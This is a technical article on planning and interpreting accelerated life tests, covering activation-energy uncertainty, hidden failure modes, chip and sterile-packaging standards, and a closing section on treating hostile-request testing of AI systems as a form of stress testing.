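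For a line fitted by least squares, as this one was, the variance of the predicted log life at a point x is

σ²[1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(x_i − x̄)²]

where x stands for 1/(kT), x̄ is its average over the n units tested, and σ is the scatter of log life around the line. The second term grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the data. At 180°C, only ten degrees below the coolest test, the 95% limits on typical life lie a factor of about 1.2 above and below the estimate. If someone wanted to use the same insulation at 100°C, the factor would be 1.7.

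These limits depend on the straight line being correct. The lives of the ten units at 260°C were much more scattered than those of the other units, and Maghsoodloo suspects that they failed through a different mechanism. Excluding them raises Ea from 0.65 to 0.71 eV. The predicted life then goes up by only 9% at 180°C, which is close to the test temperatures, but by 54% at 100°C, which is far below them.

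With only one stress level, there is no line to fit. Suppose n units run for t hours at one high temperature and none fails. Under the Weibull model, the probability of this result is

exp[−n(AF × t/η)^β]

The probability that all units survive the test depends on the acceleration factor (AF) and the characteristic life in use (η) only through the ratio AF/η. A product with an AF of 80 and a long life in use therefore has the same probability as one with an AF of 20 and a quarter of that life. More survivors at the same temperature cannot distinguish the two cases, so a test without failures at a single stress level provides no information about AF.

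Failures at a single stress level aren't enough to estimate the acceleration factor either, since they only show how long units last at that level. In Maghsoodloo's notes, ten bonds between two different metals lasted an average of 190 hours at 100°C. The notes give an Ea of 0.9 to 1.1 eV for this kind of failure. The average life at 25°C would be about 217,000 hours, or 25 years, with an Ea of 0.9 eV, and 118 years with an Ea of 1.1 eV.

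### A worked plan

For example, an electronic component might have to last 87,600 hours, or ten years of continuous use, at 55°C. The manufacturer wants to demonstrate 95% reliability with 95% confidence and can test for 2,000 hours, about 12 weeks, at 125°C. Its engineers assume, based on earlier products, that β is 2 and Ea is 0.7 eV.

The temperatures are 328.15 K and 398.15 K. Dividing the difference between their reciprocals, 0.000536 per kelvin, by Boltzmann's constant gives 6.22 per electronvolt. Multiplying by 0.7 eV gives 4.35, so AF = exp(4.35), or about 78. The 2,000 hours on test therefore represent about 155,300 hours of use, or 1.77 times the required life. With β equal to 2, each unit counts as 1.77², or 3.14, units that each survive one required life. The plan formula from the last section divides the usual 58.4 units by 3.14, which gives 18.6. The manufacturer needs 19 units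 instead of 59, and the test takes 12 weeks instead of ten years.

Suppose all 19 units survive but the true activation energy is 0.5 eV. The acceleration factor is then about 22, and the test represents only 5.1 years of use. Each unit counts as about a quarter of a unit tested for one life, so the sample is equivalent to about five such units. A product with exactly 95% reliability would pass 77.5% of the time, so the confidence in the claim is 22.5%. At 95% confidence, the result would demonstrate a reliability of only 55%.

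The table shows how the same plan depends on Ea:

| True Ea | AF | Years of use represented | Confidence from 19 survivors | Units needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 eV | 145 | 33.0 | Over 99.9% | 6 |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 17.7 | 95% | 19 |
| 0.6 eV | 42 | 9.5 | 59% | 65 |
| 0.5 eV | 22 | 5.1 | 22.5% | 224 |

All four values are plausible for some common failure mechanisms. The online textbook chapter *Accelerated Life Testing*, for example, gives a typical range of 0.5 to 1.0 eV for corrosion and electromigration, and advises engineers to try a range of values when they don't know Ea. A cautious planner who knew only that the component fails by corrosion would have to assume 0.5 eV and test 224 units, or run the 19 units for over nine months.

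Wear-out makes a small-sample test more sensitive to errors in AF, and the sensitivity grows with β. If the true AF is smaller than the assumed one by a factor of f, each unit counts for only 1/f^β of what was assumed. Here f is about 3.5, so each unit counts for about one-twelfth of what the engineers assumed. If β were 3, it would count for about one-fortieth.

The plan's confidence level falls to 90% if the true Ea is 0.677 eV, only 0.023 eV below the assumed value. In the motor-insulation test, 40 failures gave an estimate of Ea with a standard error of 0.033 eV. A dedicated experiment of that size would therefore be too imprecise to support the 19-unit plan. The engineers would need far more failure data from similar components, or they could plan with the lower end of their estimate and test more units.

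### Physical and empirical models

Everything so far assumes that the chosen formula still holds from the coolest test down to use conditions, where there are usually few or no failures to check it against. Escobar and Meeker judge this assumption differently depending on where the formula comes from.

They accept a physical model, one based on a theory of the failure process, when engineers understand the mechanism well and the theory covers the whole range from test to use conditions. The theory may be much simpler than the process, as when a single slow reaction controls a long chain of steps. They consider such detailed physical or chemical knowledge the best justification, but acknowledge that engineers often lack it and the time and money to acquire it.

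An empirical model has no such theory behind it, but Escobar and Meeker accept that extensive experience with the same combination of stress and failure mechanism may justify using one. They also cite the reliability engineer Ralph Evans, who argued in 1977 that urgency is not a justification, even if an accelerated test is the only option.

A model can fit the test data well and still extrapolate badly. In one analysis of light-emitting diodes, analysts added a term that let the effect of temperature depend on the current, which improved the fit at the highest stresses. But when they extrapolated to normal temperature and current, the model predicted that the diodes would fail sooner in normal use than in the accelerated test. That error is easy to catch, but other wrong extrapolations can look reasonable.

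In Escobar and Meeker's example, engineers compressed metal springs by different amounts and counted cycles to failure. If life follows a power law in the amount of compression, a tenth of the springs are estimated to fail by about 900 million cycles in use. If it follows an exponential law, the estimate is 84 million. The data favoured the power law but could not rule out the exponential one. The engineers relied on their experience of the same kind of failure in similar materials, which led them to believe that the power law was close to the truth.

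In McGrath and Burke's case study, a manufacturer tested 23 electronic components at each of seven voltages from 2.5 to 5 kilovolts, for use at 2.1 kilovolts. None failed at 2.5 or 2.75 kilovolts during the six-month test. The paper compares three curves relating life to voltage and adopts a quadratic solely because it fits best by a standard statistical criterion. It puts the median life at 2.1 kilovolts at about 170 times the median at 3 kilovolts, the next voltage tested above 2.75. The paper is about planning tests and uses the quadratic as an illustration. The quadratic would not meet Escobar and Meeker's standard for supporting a claim about life in use, because they give quadratics as an example of curves that can fit well but extrapolate badly.

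The two kinds of model overlap. Svante Arrhenius found his relation by observation in the late nineteenth century, and Eyring later supplied a theory for it. The inverse power law for voltage has only a partial explanation. If the strength of insulation declines as a power of time, and the insulation fails once its strength drops below the applied voltage, then life follows an inverse power law. But this derivation assumes the form of the decline instead of explaining it at the molecular level, so Escobar and Meeker still class the law as empirical. The main evidence for the law is that it has worked on similar insulation, so it has less support for a new material.

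A shorter extrapolation is safer whichever kind of model engineers use. Evans wrote in 1991 that acceleration factors of 10 are not unreasonable, but that much larger ones tend to involve "lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic". This is one engineer's judgement, and a well-studied mechanism may justify more. The 19-unit plan uses a factor of 78. With a factor of 10, its components would have to run for about 21 months instead of 12 weeks.

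## Where extrapolation from stress fails in hardware

Some predictions from accelerated tests have been badly wrong. *Reliability Data Analysis Experiences* (Meeker, 2016) describes a new lead-acid battery that AT&T introduced in 1972. Its predicted life, based on an accelerated test, was 70 years. Hundreds of thousands went into service during the 1970s, but problems began in 1978, and a large proportion of the batteries had to be replaced.

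Meeker's other example is a refrigerator compressor that General Electric designed and tested between 1983 and 1986. The company stopped accelerated testing after a year without a failure, and by 1987 more than a million compressors were in service. The first failed after a year and a half, and nearly all of them would have failed early. Replacing every compressor the company could find cost more than $450 million.

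According to Meeker, such disasters usually involve a failure mode nobody anticipated and several mistakes at once, so neither case shows how much damage a bad extrapolation does by itself. *Pitfalls of accelerated testing* (Meeker and Escobar, 1998) warns that the extrapolation in every accelerated test raises serious concerns. *More Pitfalls of Accelerated Tests* (Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos, 2013) describes specific mistakes, including extrapolating too far, testing whole systems and neglecting idle time. *Using Accelerated Life Testing to Assess Warranty Risk*, from the reliability consultancy Quanterion, says the most significant potential problem is that failures on test may not represent those in normal use.

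### Failures that use would never cause

High stress can start a failure mechanism that doesn't operate in normal use. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of insulation for high-performance electromagnets at five levels between 100 and 361 kilovolts per millimetre. In normal use the insulation would operate at 50. Over the four lower test levels, life fell with voltage roughly as the inverse power law predicts. At the highest level the insulation failed in a different way, probably because heat built up inside it, and the analysts left those results out.

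A test of light-emitting diodes had the same problem at its harshest setting, 130°C and 40 milliamperes. When engineers first included the results from that setting, they calculated physically impossible lifetimes for normal use.

When engineers fit a line to failure times, extra failures at high stress can make a product look more reliable, even though they would make it look worse in a count of survivors. Suppose a component for use at 55°C is tested at 85°C and 125°C. Its only failure mechanism in use has an activation energy (Ea) of 0.7 eV. If a new mechanism halves the component's life only at 125°C, the line through the two results becomes steeper and the estimated Ea rises to 0.91 eV. The predicted life at 55°C is then almost twice the true life.

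Failure times at a third temperature may reveal this error, but opening the failed units is the most direct check. If the units at the highest stress failed through a different mechanism, engineers can discard the data from that stress level, as they did with the insulation and the diodes, and extrapolate from the lower levels. A test therefore needs enough failures at the lower levels to support the extrapolation on their own.

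### One failure mode hiding another

A test can also miss a failure mechanism that matters in use when the stress barely speeds it up. The component in the last section had to last ten years at 55°C, and its manufacturer planned to test 19 units for 2,000 hours at 125°C. That temperature increase accelerates a mechanism with an Ea of 1.0 eV about 500 times, but one with an Ea of 0.3 eV only about 6.5 times. The 2,000 hours on test therefore represent 114 years of use for the first mechanism and about a year and a half for the second.

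If all 19 units survive and β is 2 for both mechanisms, the test demonstrates at 95% confidence that at least 99.9% of components will last ten years without failing through the 1.0 eV mechanism. It demonstrates almost nothing about the 0.3 eV mechanism. If that mechanism had a characteristic life of eight years, 79% of components would fail through it within ten years, yet all 19 units would still survive it during the test about half the time.

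Failures on test don't necessarily reveal the problem. In the following example, both mechanisms are present and β is again 2. The percentages give the share of units that each mechanism would cause to fail if it acted alone:

| | Ea = 1.0 eV | Ea = 0.3 eV |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristic life at 55°C | 100 years | 8 years |
| Characteristic life at 125°C | 1,750 hours | 10,850 hours |
| Failures within 2,000 hours at 125°C | 73% | 3% |
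| Failures within ten years at 55°C | 1% | 79% |

About 14 of the 19 units would fail during the test, and there is a 70% chance that none would fail through the 0.3 eV mechanism. The engineers could examine every failed unit, correctly identify the 1.0 eV mechanism and use the right acceleration factor for it. They would still conclude that 99% of components will last ten years, when only about a fifth will.

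A cooler test distorts the order of failures less. At 85°C, the acceleration factor is about 2.4 for the 0.3 eV mechanism and about 19 for the other, and the 0.3 eV mechanism causes most of the early failures, as it does in use. But its characteristic life at that temperature is still more than three years, so engineers would need a long test or many units to observe the failures it causes.

A manufacturer could instead plan for the lowest plausible activation energy (Ea). With an Ea of 0.3 eV, demonstrating 95% reliability at 95% confidence would take about 2,700 units for 2,000 hours, or 19 units for 2.7 years. Few projects could supply that many units or wait that long. To shorten the test, the manufacturer needs either evidence that no mechanism with such a low Ea matters in its component, or a different stress, such as voltage, that accelerates the mechanism more.

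A stress that speeds up one kind of failure can slow another. High humidity speeds up corrosion, but Escobar and Meeker note that engineers lower the humidity to accelerate tests of products that fail by drying out. Testing such a product at high humidity would make it look more durable than it is.

Faster use can also hide failures, because some damage happens while a product stands idle. *Role of Accelerated Testing in Attaining High Reliability in Small Production Quantity* (Loescher, 2011) describes work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear-weapons laboratory, on a mechanism like a garage door in a corrosive atmosphere. The engineers accelerated the corrosion and shortened the time the mechanism stood still between movements. Loescher warns that the test could have misled them if the mechanism failed mainly by corroding in place and sticking.

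### Analysing each failure mode separately

When units on test fail in several ways, engineers can estimate a separate β and acceleration factor for each. If a motor's bearing fails after 800 hours, its insulation lasted at least 800 hours. In the analysis of insulation life, that motor therefore counts as unfailed at 800 hours. Engineers extrapolate each failure mode to use conditions and then combine them:

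R(t) = R₁(t) × R₂(t) × …

where each factor is the probability of lasting to age t without that kind of failure. The multiplication assumes that the failure modes occur independently.

Meeker gives an example of the mixing of failure modes that Abernethy warned against, using field records of 30 electrical devices with a design life of 300,000 cycles. Fifteen failed from surges, seven wore out and eight were still working. A single Weibull curve fitted to all the failures has a β of 0.93, which suggests that the risk of failure falls slightly with age. Using data on jet-engine parts, Meeker also notes that a change of slope on a Weibull plot often means that a different failure mode has appeared.

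Separate analysis requires knowing why each unit failed, which is another reason to examine the failed units. It also covers only the failure modes that engineers have seen or suspected. In the example above, it would give a correct estimate for the 1.0 eV mechanism and probably leave out the 0.3 eV mechanism.

Extrapolation becomes harder as the number of parts in a product grows, which helps explain why Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos count accelerated life tests of whole systems among the pitfalls. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a report on defence systems, considers such tests most useful when one failure mode predominates and depends on a single stress, so engineers mostly apply them to components. However, Loescher cautions that tests on isolated parts may miss failures in the connections and interactions between them. A reasonable programme would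 use component tests to estimate acceleration factors and run complete products under milder conditions to look for the failures that component tests miss.

### Uncertainty that a confidence interval leaves out

A confidence interval assumes the model is right, so it accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that another model would fit the test data about as well and predict a different reliability in use.

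For the generator insulation in the last section, the inverse power law predicted ageing about 23 times as fast at 170 volts per millimetre, the lowest level tested, as in use. An exponential law can predict the same change in life between 170 and 220, the highest level tested. Between those levels, the lives predicted by the two laws differ by at most about 8%, but the exponential law predicts ageing only about ten times as fast at 170 as in use.

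The test could not reliably have distinguished these curves. Among the 15 specimens at 200 volts per millimetre, the first failed after 1,759 hours and eight were still working when the test stopped at 6,480 hours. A difference of 8% would be too small to detect amid that scatter. Escobar and Meeker caution that accelerated test data can usually reveal only the most serious faults in a model, and typically provide no useful check near use conditions.

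Their remedy is to vary the model and see how far the answer moves. For a stress x, such as voltage or the compression of a spring, the analyst replaces ln x in the life equation with

W = (x^λ − 1)/λ

and repeats the fit for different values of λ. As λ approaches 0, W becomes ln x and the model is the power law. When λ is 1, life depends exponentially on the stress. For the springs in the last section, analysts tried values from −1 to 2, and moving λ from 0 to 1 reduced the estimated life by more than a factor of ten. The engineers favoured the power law, but Escobar and Meeker suggest that a conservative design could assume a λ of 1.

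If a product meets its requirement at every plausible value of λ, the choice of model hardly matters. If it passes at only some values, the claim depends on the choice, and engineers need outside evidence to support that choice. This check covers only the alternatives the analyst includes. Varying λ wouldn't reveal a second failure mechanism, for instance.

Uncertainty about the model is especially easy to overlook when nothing fails. Loescher reports another test at Sandia in which seven circuit cards ran at 65°C for 1,184 hours without a failure. The engineers assumed an Ea of 0.7 eV and estimated, with 90% confidence, a reliability of 94% for one year at 20°C. With that Ea, heating from 20°C to 65°C gives an acceleration factor of 40, so the test is equivalent to 5.4 years of use for each card and about 38 years for all seven together. The 94% follows from this total if the risk of failure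 is constant.

With an Ea of 0.5 eV, the same seven survivors demonstrate a reliability of only 84% at 90% confidence, and with 0.3 eV they demonstrate 61%. The 90% confidence does not account for the uncertainty in Ea. The exact figure mattered less here because Loescher concluded that the electronics would need periodic replacement anyway, but a similar claim about a part that nobody can replace would need much better evidence for the Ea.

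### Putting more units at low stress

Engineers can reduce uncertainty about the model by testing closer to use conditions, but they then need more units because fewer fail. For this reason, Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos list dividing the units equally among stress levels as a mistake. It produces many failures far from use conditions and few close to them.

Engineers can also keep each stress moderate by combining two, such as temperature and voltage, and still finish the test in the available time. They then have to estimate whether the effect of one depends on the level of the other, which takes more data.

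Analysts also have to choose variables that match the failure mechanism. If insulation fails because of the voltage across each millimetre, doubling both its thickness and the applied voltage leaves that stress unchanged. If an analyst treats total voltage and thickness as separate stresses, the effect of one will depend strongly on the other, although the mechanism may be simple. Escobar and Meeker report that simple models with the right form have generally proved more useful than elaborate ones with many parameters.

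### Highly accelerated life testing

Unlike the tests described so far, highly accelerated life testing (HALT) is meant to find weaknesses in a design so engineers can fix them, not to estimate how long the product will last. According to the National Research Council, engineers typically expose a product to increasing temperature and vibration, separately and together, and to rapid changes between hot and cold. They rarely include humidity because its effects take too long to appear.

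After each failure, engineers look for the root cause and decide whether it could also occur in normal use. If it could, they change the design or the manufacturing process. This judgement matters because extreme conditions cause many failures that normal use would not. Escobar and Meeker cite a case from Nelson in which a costly effort went into removing a failure mode that would never have occurred in use.

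Engineers often don't need to know the exact probability of failure. Loescher describes a field test in which a signal cable was slightly longer than the recommended maximum of about 1,200 metres. The team could have tested cables of different lengths to see how reliability depended on length, but the customer chose to add a repeater, which boosts the signal partway along the cable, because this was cheaper and more certain to work.

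Predicting normal use from HALT results is a much weaker inference, which Escobar and Meeker call "very risky". They point out that engineers use the results to change the product, so the units sold differ from those tested. The National Research Council adds that the tests are too short and the stresses too extreme to assess reliability. In a review of accelerated testing, Collins, Freels and colleagues (2013) describe a significant conflict between testing to find and remove defects and testing to predict reliability. They also find some confusion in the literature about what the different test names mean.

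Some engineers have nevertheless proposed using highly accelerated tests to demonstrate reliability. *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* (Edward Thomas, Sandia National Laboratories, 2015) examines this practice. In the extreme cases it describes, engineers expose a minimal number of units, often from a pre-production batch, to a single stress far above normal use. If very few or none fail, they might claim to have demonstrated a certain reliability in use. The claim requires that they have identified the dominant failure mechanism, that the stress accelerates it, and that they know how the probability of failure depends on the stress. Thomas considers what such a test can establish when that dependence is uncertain, and recommends more informative tests.

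The formulas from earlier sections show how fragile such a claim can be. For the earlier component that must last ten years at 55°C, with a β of 2 and an assumed Ea of 0.7 eV, the acceleration factor at 175°C would be about 756. Three units surviving for 511 hours, about three weeks, would then demonstrate 95% reliability at 95% confidence.

If the true Ea is 0.5 eV, however, the three survivors demonstrate a reliability of only 10% at that confidence. The same error reduced the reliability demonstrated by the 19-unit plan at 125°C to 55%. The error has a larger effect on the smaller test because it applies over a larger temperature difference. The calculation also assumes that the component fails in the same way at 175°C as at 55°C, which is less likely at such a high temperature.

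A safer approach is to use HALT first, fix what it reveals, and then run a separate test on production units at several moderate stress levels. Planning the second test takes statistical expertise that an organisation may not routinely apply. A later Sandia report, King's *Robustness of Asymptotic Optimal Accelerated Test Plans to Small-Sample Settings*, noted that the laboratories had no known guideline for designing accelerated tests, although they used them often and the statistical literature on the subject was large.

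### Measuring degradation

Engineers who have few units to test can measure how the units deteriorate instead of waiting for them to fail. For example, springs lose stiffness, cracks grow and electrical resistance drifts. According to the National Research Council, such tests often provide more information from the same number of units, and information more directly related to the failure mechanism. This gives engineers a better basis for choosing a model.

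In the diode test mentioned above, a diode counted as failed when its light output fell to 60% of the initial value. None had failed by the end of the test. The analysts plotted each diode's loss of light against the square root of time, which gave a roughly straight line, and extended that line to the failure level. A diode that had lost 10% of its light after 1,000 hours, for example, would reach the failure level, a 40% loss, after 16,000 hours. The analysts used these predicted failure times to estimate the effects of temperature and current.

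Degradation can also reveal a problem before any unit fails. Loescher describes concern that gold and indium might mix in a spacecraft's infrared sensor while it waited at room temperature for launch. In small test samples left over from manufacturing, leakage current had risen during storage, and electron microscopy showed that the barrier between the metals did not cover them properly. Samples aged at 50°C then degraded as expected. All the samples might still have passed a pass-or-fail test.

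Engineers must still extrapolate from these measurements. The diode analysis assumes that light loss will keep following the square root of time, and it also makes assumptions about how temperature and current affect that loss. The engineers must also measure the kind of damage that eventually causes failure. They can learn little about a motor's insulation from its bearing wear, and some products fail suddenly with no measurable deterioration beforehand.

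## How electronics and medical packaging use accelerated results

Makers of integrated circuits and sterile medical packaging routinely sell products based on accelerated tests at a single high temperature, often with no failures. The acceleration factor can't be determined from such a test alone, so both industries also rely on prior knowledge and on what they learn after the test.

### What engineers need to know before the test

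The 2013 edition of IEC 62506, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on accelerated testing, distinguishes tests for finding weaknesses, such as HALT, from quantitative tests for predicting failures in normal use. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Product Accelerated Testing* (2023) adopts this text unchanged.

For a quantitative test at raised stress, engineers need an acceleration factor based on the physics of a specific failure. They also need to know how failure times are distributed, which they learn from separate accelerated tests. Finally, they need to know the stresses the product will meet in use, because the test must do at least as much damage as a full life of use, plus some margin. A zero-failure test of a few units can therefore meet the standard only if someone has already tested similar units to failure.

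The standard bases all accelerated testing on cumulative damage. Each hour of use takes away some of the product's strength, and an hour at higher stress takes away more.

### High-temperature operating life tests

In a high-temperature operating life test, a manufacturer keeps chips powered and working in an oven. The semiconductor industry's standards body, JEDEC, specifies the test in JESD47, *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits*. Under the 2018 edition, the manufacturer runs 77 devices from each of three production lots, 231 in all, for 1,000 hours at 125°C, and none may fail. JEDEC published the current edition in August 2025.

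The sample size matches the success-run formula, which gives 230 units for 99% reliability at 90% confidence. JEDEC therefore uses heat to shorten the test, not to reduce the sample size. The acceleration factor is about 78 for use at 55°C with an activation energy (Ea) of 0.7 eV, as in the worked plan for a ten-year component. The 1,000 hours then represent about nine years of use.

Chipmakers usually convert the result into a failure rate, which they express in failures per billion device-hours, or FIT. If n devices run for t hours without a failure and the risk is constant, the upper limit on the failure rate in use is

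λ = −ln(1 − C) / (n × t × AF)

Here 231 × 1,000 × 78 gives about 18 million equivalent device-hours. The upper limit on the failure rate is about 51 FIT at 60% confidence and 166 FIT at 95%. Webber's *Calculating FIT for a Mission Profile* (2015), a guide from the chipmaker Texas Instruments, gives the same limit at 60% and calls that confidence level typical for industrial calculations. That level is lenient, since a chip with a true rate of 51 FIT would pass the test 40% of the time.

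In the NASA presentation *Statistical Interpretation of Life Test*, Chen (2023) calculates failure-rate limits at the test temperature of 3,967 FIT at 60% confidence and 12,968 FIT at 95%. The limits for normal use differ from these only because of the acceleration factor.

The formula adds hours from different devices as if they were interchangeable, which is correct only if the risk of failure is constant. This assumption can be unsafe for chips that must last longer than the nine years the test represents. If the risk is constant, 231 survivors mean, at 95% confidence, that no more than 2.9% of chips will fail within 20 years. If the chips wear out with a β of 3, the same result gives a limit of almost 14%.

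JEDEC covers wear-out separately. It requires a manufacturer introducing a new fabrication technology to have test results available for at least five known wear-out mechanisms. These include electromigration, in which current gradually moves metal atoms along a conductor, and the breakdown of the thin insulating layers inside transistors. According to Chen, engineers study such mechanisms on specially designed test structures. The results indicate when wear-out begins, which may be after the 1,000-hour test ends.

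### Where the activation energy comes from

For the operating life test, engineers take Ea from earlier work. JEDEC's *Methods for Calculating Failure Rates in Units of FITs* (2021), which covers failures that occur at a constant rate, allows them to assume a value based on prior knowledge or on the signs a failure mechanism leaves on failed parts. For initial estimates, it refers them to another JEDEC publication on failure mechanisms.

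The choice of Ea can matter more than the choice of confidence level. For 231 devices that run for 1,000 hours at 125°C without a failure, the limits at 55°C are:

| Assumed Ea | AF | Years of use represented | Limit at 60% confidence | Limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 eV | 12 | 1.4 | 331 FIT | 1,081 FIT |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 8.9 | 51 FIT | 166 FIT |
| 1.0 eV | 501 | 57 | 8 FIT | 26 FIT |

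JEDEC gives the 0.4 eV case as a warning that 1,000 hours may represent far less than nine years. The chipmaker Renesas, by contrast, describes a default of 1.0 eV when no device fails and 0.7 eV when a device fails through an unknown mechanism. A test without failures is not evidence for the higher value, yet on these data, using 1.0 eV instead of 0.7 eV makes the reported limit more than six times lower.

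Webber reports that Texas Instruments normally runs its tests above the maximum rated voltage as well as at high temperature, but counts only the acceleration from temperature. If the extra voltage also speeds up the relevant failure mechanism, the true acceleration factor is higher than the calculated one.

### Evidence from related chips

A limit of 51 FIT is high for a modern chip. Texas Instruments listed 2.26 FIT at 55°C for one of its processors, with 60% confidence and an Ea of 0.7 eV. Demonstrating that rate in 1,000 hours at 125°C would require testing about 5,200 devices with no failures. JEDEC cautions that estimating failure rates usually requires larger samples than its qualification tests use.

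Manufacturers can use earlier results from what JEDEC calls a qualification family, a group of chips with the same fabrication process, the same design rules and similar circuits. A new chip from a family that has already qualified may need only one lot of 77 devices instead of the full 231. If all 77 survive, the test shows with 90% confidence that no more than about 3% of devices would fail it, compared with 1% if all 231 survive. The manufacturer relies on the family's earlier results for the remaining evidence.

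This reliance means that if two chips both passed without failures, the one with the lower published FIT value may simply belong to a group with more tested devices. Webber warns customers not to assume that chip is more reliable.

### Use at many temperatures

Few chips spend their whole lives at 55°C. Engineers therefore draw up a mission profile, which lists the share of time a chip will spend at each temperature. They convert the test result to a failure rate at each temperature and average those rates, weighted by time.

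In an example from Webber, a chip's estimated failure rate runs from 0.01 FIT at −5°C to 19.88 FIT at 85°C, with a weighted average of 1.90 FIT. Applying the 85°C rate to the chip's whole life would overstate the average tenfold. The chip spends only 7% of its time at 75°C or 85°C, but those hours contribute almost half of the total, so a good estimate requires accurate knowledge of conditions that are rare in use.

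### Failures that heat does not speed up

Heat can leave some failure mechanisms unaffected, so JEDEC combines the operating life test with tests that use other stresses, such as humidity and repeated heating and cooling. A low-temperature test checks for transistor damage from fast-moving electrons. Some memory chips also run for 500 hours at room temperature, because certain faults that cause data loss can disappear when the chip is hot.

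Radiation can cause a soft error, which flips a stored bit without damaging the chip. JEDEC's test for how often this happens can use as few as three devices, which engineers expose to a particle beam or a source of alpha particles. The principle of cumulative damage doesn't apply here, because each error comes from a particle strike rather than from aging. The beam produces enough errors to count, and engineers can measure how much more intense the radiation is than in normal use, so they don't have to infer the error rate from a few surviving units.

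### Accelerated ageing of sterile packaging

A sterile medical device usually comes in a sealed pouch or tray that must keep microbes out until someone opens it. Over the years, plastics can become brittle and seals can weaken. Manufacturers rarely want to wait five years before selling a new package with a five-year expiry date, so they store samples in a warm chamber and then test the seals and materials.

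They usually follow ASTM F1980, a guide to accelerated ageing of sterile packaging and medical devices. It uses a simplified form of the Arrhenius relation:

AF = Q₁₀^((T_test − T_storage)/10)

Q₁₀ is the factor by which the ageing reactions speed up for each 10°C rise, and it is usually set to 2. If the package will be stored at 25°C and the chamber is at 55°C, the difference is 30°C and the acceleration factor is 2³, or 8. The chamber then simulates one year of storage in about 46 days and five years in about 228.

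The rule that ageing doubles in speed every 10°C assumes an activation energy (Ea) of about 0.58 eV between these two temperatures. If the reaction that weakens the seal has an Ea of 0.7 eV, the 46 days represent about 18 months and the test is stricter than it needs to be. If the Ea is 0.4 eV, they represent only about six months and the test is not strict enough. ASTM advises manufacturers to use a conservative factor when they know little about a material, and accepts a higher one if they can document that it matches real ageing.

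The guide also limits the rule's use to temperatures well below those at which a plastic melts or softens, and ASTM generally recommends no more than 60°C. The 2021 edition covers humidity, which matters for materials that absorb water. A factor of 8 is within the limit of about 10 that Evans considered reasonable, and is about a tenth of the factor in the chip test.

Paper conservation shows how much the assumed factor matters. R. H. Rasch's 1929 method treats three days at 100°C as equivalent to 18 to 25 years of natural ageing. If natural ageing takes place at 25°C, this means the reactions speed up by a factor of about 2.8 to 2.9 for every 10°C. With a factor of 2, three days would equal only about a year and a half. In the 1950s, researchers began to criticise dry-heat tests at a single temperature, because humidity also affects the reactions and different reactions have different activation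 energies.

### Checking predictions against real ageing

ASTM treats an expiry date based on accelerated ageing as tentative. Manufacturers should store other samples at normal temperature at the same time and continue the study for the full claimed shelf life. Under ISO 11607-1, the international packaging standard, accelerated results are sufficient evidence for an expiry date until real-time results are available.

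The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly recommends, in guidance on several types of device, ageing samples according to ASTM F1980. For devices with plastic parts or coatings, it also recommends testing samples aged in real time to confirm that the accelerated ageing was realistic. Manufacturers can do this during and after the FDA's review and keep the results in their own files. These recommendations, which are not binding, allow a package to go on sale years before its real-time study ends.

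This is a reasonable risk if the study starts before sales do, because the stored samples are then always older than the packages on the market. If seals begin to weaken after three years, the manufacturer should see it in the samples first and can shorten the expiry date or recall the product. This protection depends on the samples resembling later production and being stored in conditions like those in hospitals and warehouses. The shelf life must also be short enough for a real-time study to be practical. For paper, which can last much longer, the Library of Congress began a comparison of artificial and natural ageing in 2000 that will take a hundred years.

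Chipmakers can learn from products in the field. If a million chips ran continuously at 55°C for a year, about 450 would fail at the 60% limit of 51 FIT. If customers reported nearly all failures and the manufacturer counted only 20, the true rate that year would be much lower than the limit. The failed chips would also show whether the assumed Ea applies to their failure mechanism.

However, a chipmaker can learn little from a year of returns about failures that take years to appear, as they did in AT&T's batteries. To assess late failures, it has to look at older products made with the same materials and fabrication process, and at its tests of individual wear-out mechanisms.

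Chipmakers and packaging manufacturers can rely on small accelerated tests mainly because they know how their products fail, have records of similar products and can check their predictions later. A new material or fabrication process weakens all three of these supports. If engineers suspect a new failure mechanism, JEDEC advises them to study how the mechanism responds to stress first, rather than apply JEDEC's standard test conditions unchanged.

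## What could serve as stress for an AI system

Heat can shorten a chip's life by speeding up the wear that comes with every hour of operation. A trained AI model doesn't wear out with use, because it consists of a fixed set of numbers, called weights, which the computer reads but doesn't change. The model that answers the millionth question is identical to the one that answered the first.

Without wear-out, developers can't use the Weibull method to reduce total testing by running fewer units for longer. If a model's questions come from the same mix every day, its risk of failure is constant (a β of 1), and a test twice as long provides exactly twice as much evidence. To demonstrate with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than one question in 10,000, developers need 29,956 answers without a failure, whether they collect them in an hour or a year.

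Testing extra copies of a model doesn't help either, because the copies are identical. Motors from the same factory differ slightly, so testing several of them gives information about that variation. Running 19 copies of a model once each is the same as running one copy 19 times, and if one copy fails a question, the others often will too. The nearest equivalent of a unit is therefore a rollout, which is one complete run of a model on a task or prompt.

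Whether a rollout fails depends on the input, the context (such as earlier messages or retrieved documents) and chance. Chance matters because a language model writes its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time and usually picks each token at random from the likely candidates. The probability of failure in use is an average over everything the model receives:

p = Σ q(x) f(x)

Here q(x) is the share of use that consists of input x with its context, and f(x) is the probability that the model fails on it. Testers can apply stress by choosing difficult inputs more often, which changes q, or by making the model more likely to fail on a given input, which changes f. An acceleration factor for an AI system is the failure probability under stress divided by the failure probability in use, rather than a ratio of lifetimes.

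Suppose a customer-service assistant fails on 1% of hostile requests and on one in 100,000 ordinary ones. If one request in 1,000 is hostile, the assistant fails on about one request in 50,000 overall, and a test of only hostile requests has an acceleration factor of 500. If one request in 100 is hostile, the factor is only 91, although neither the model nor the test has changed. A chip's acceleration factor also depends on how customers use the chip, but engineers can measure temperature more easily than the share of hostile requests.

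### Systems that age as they run

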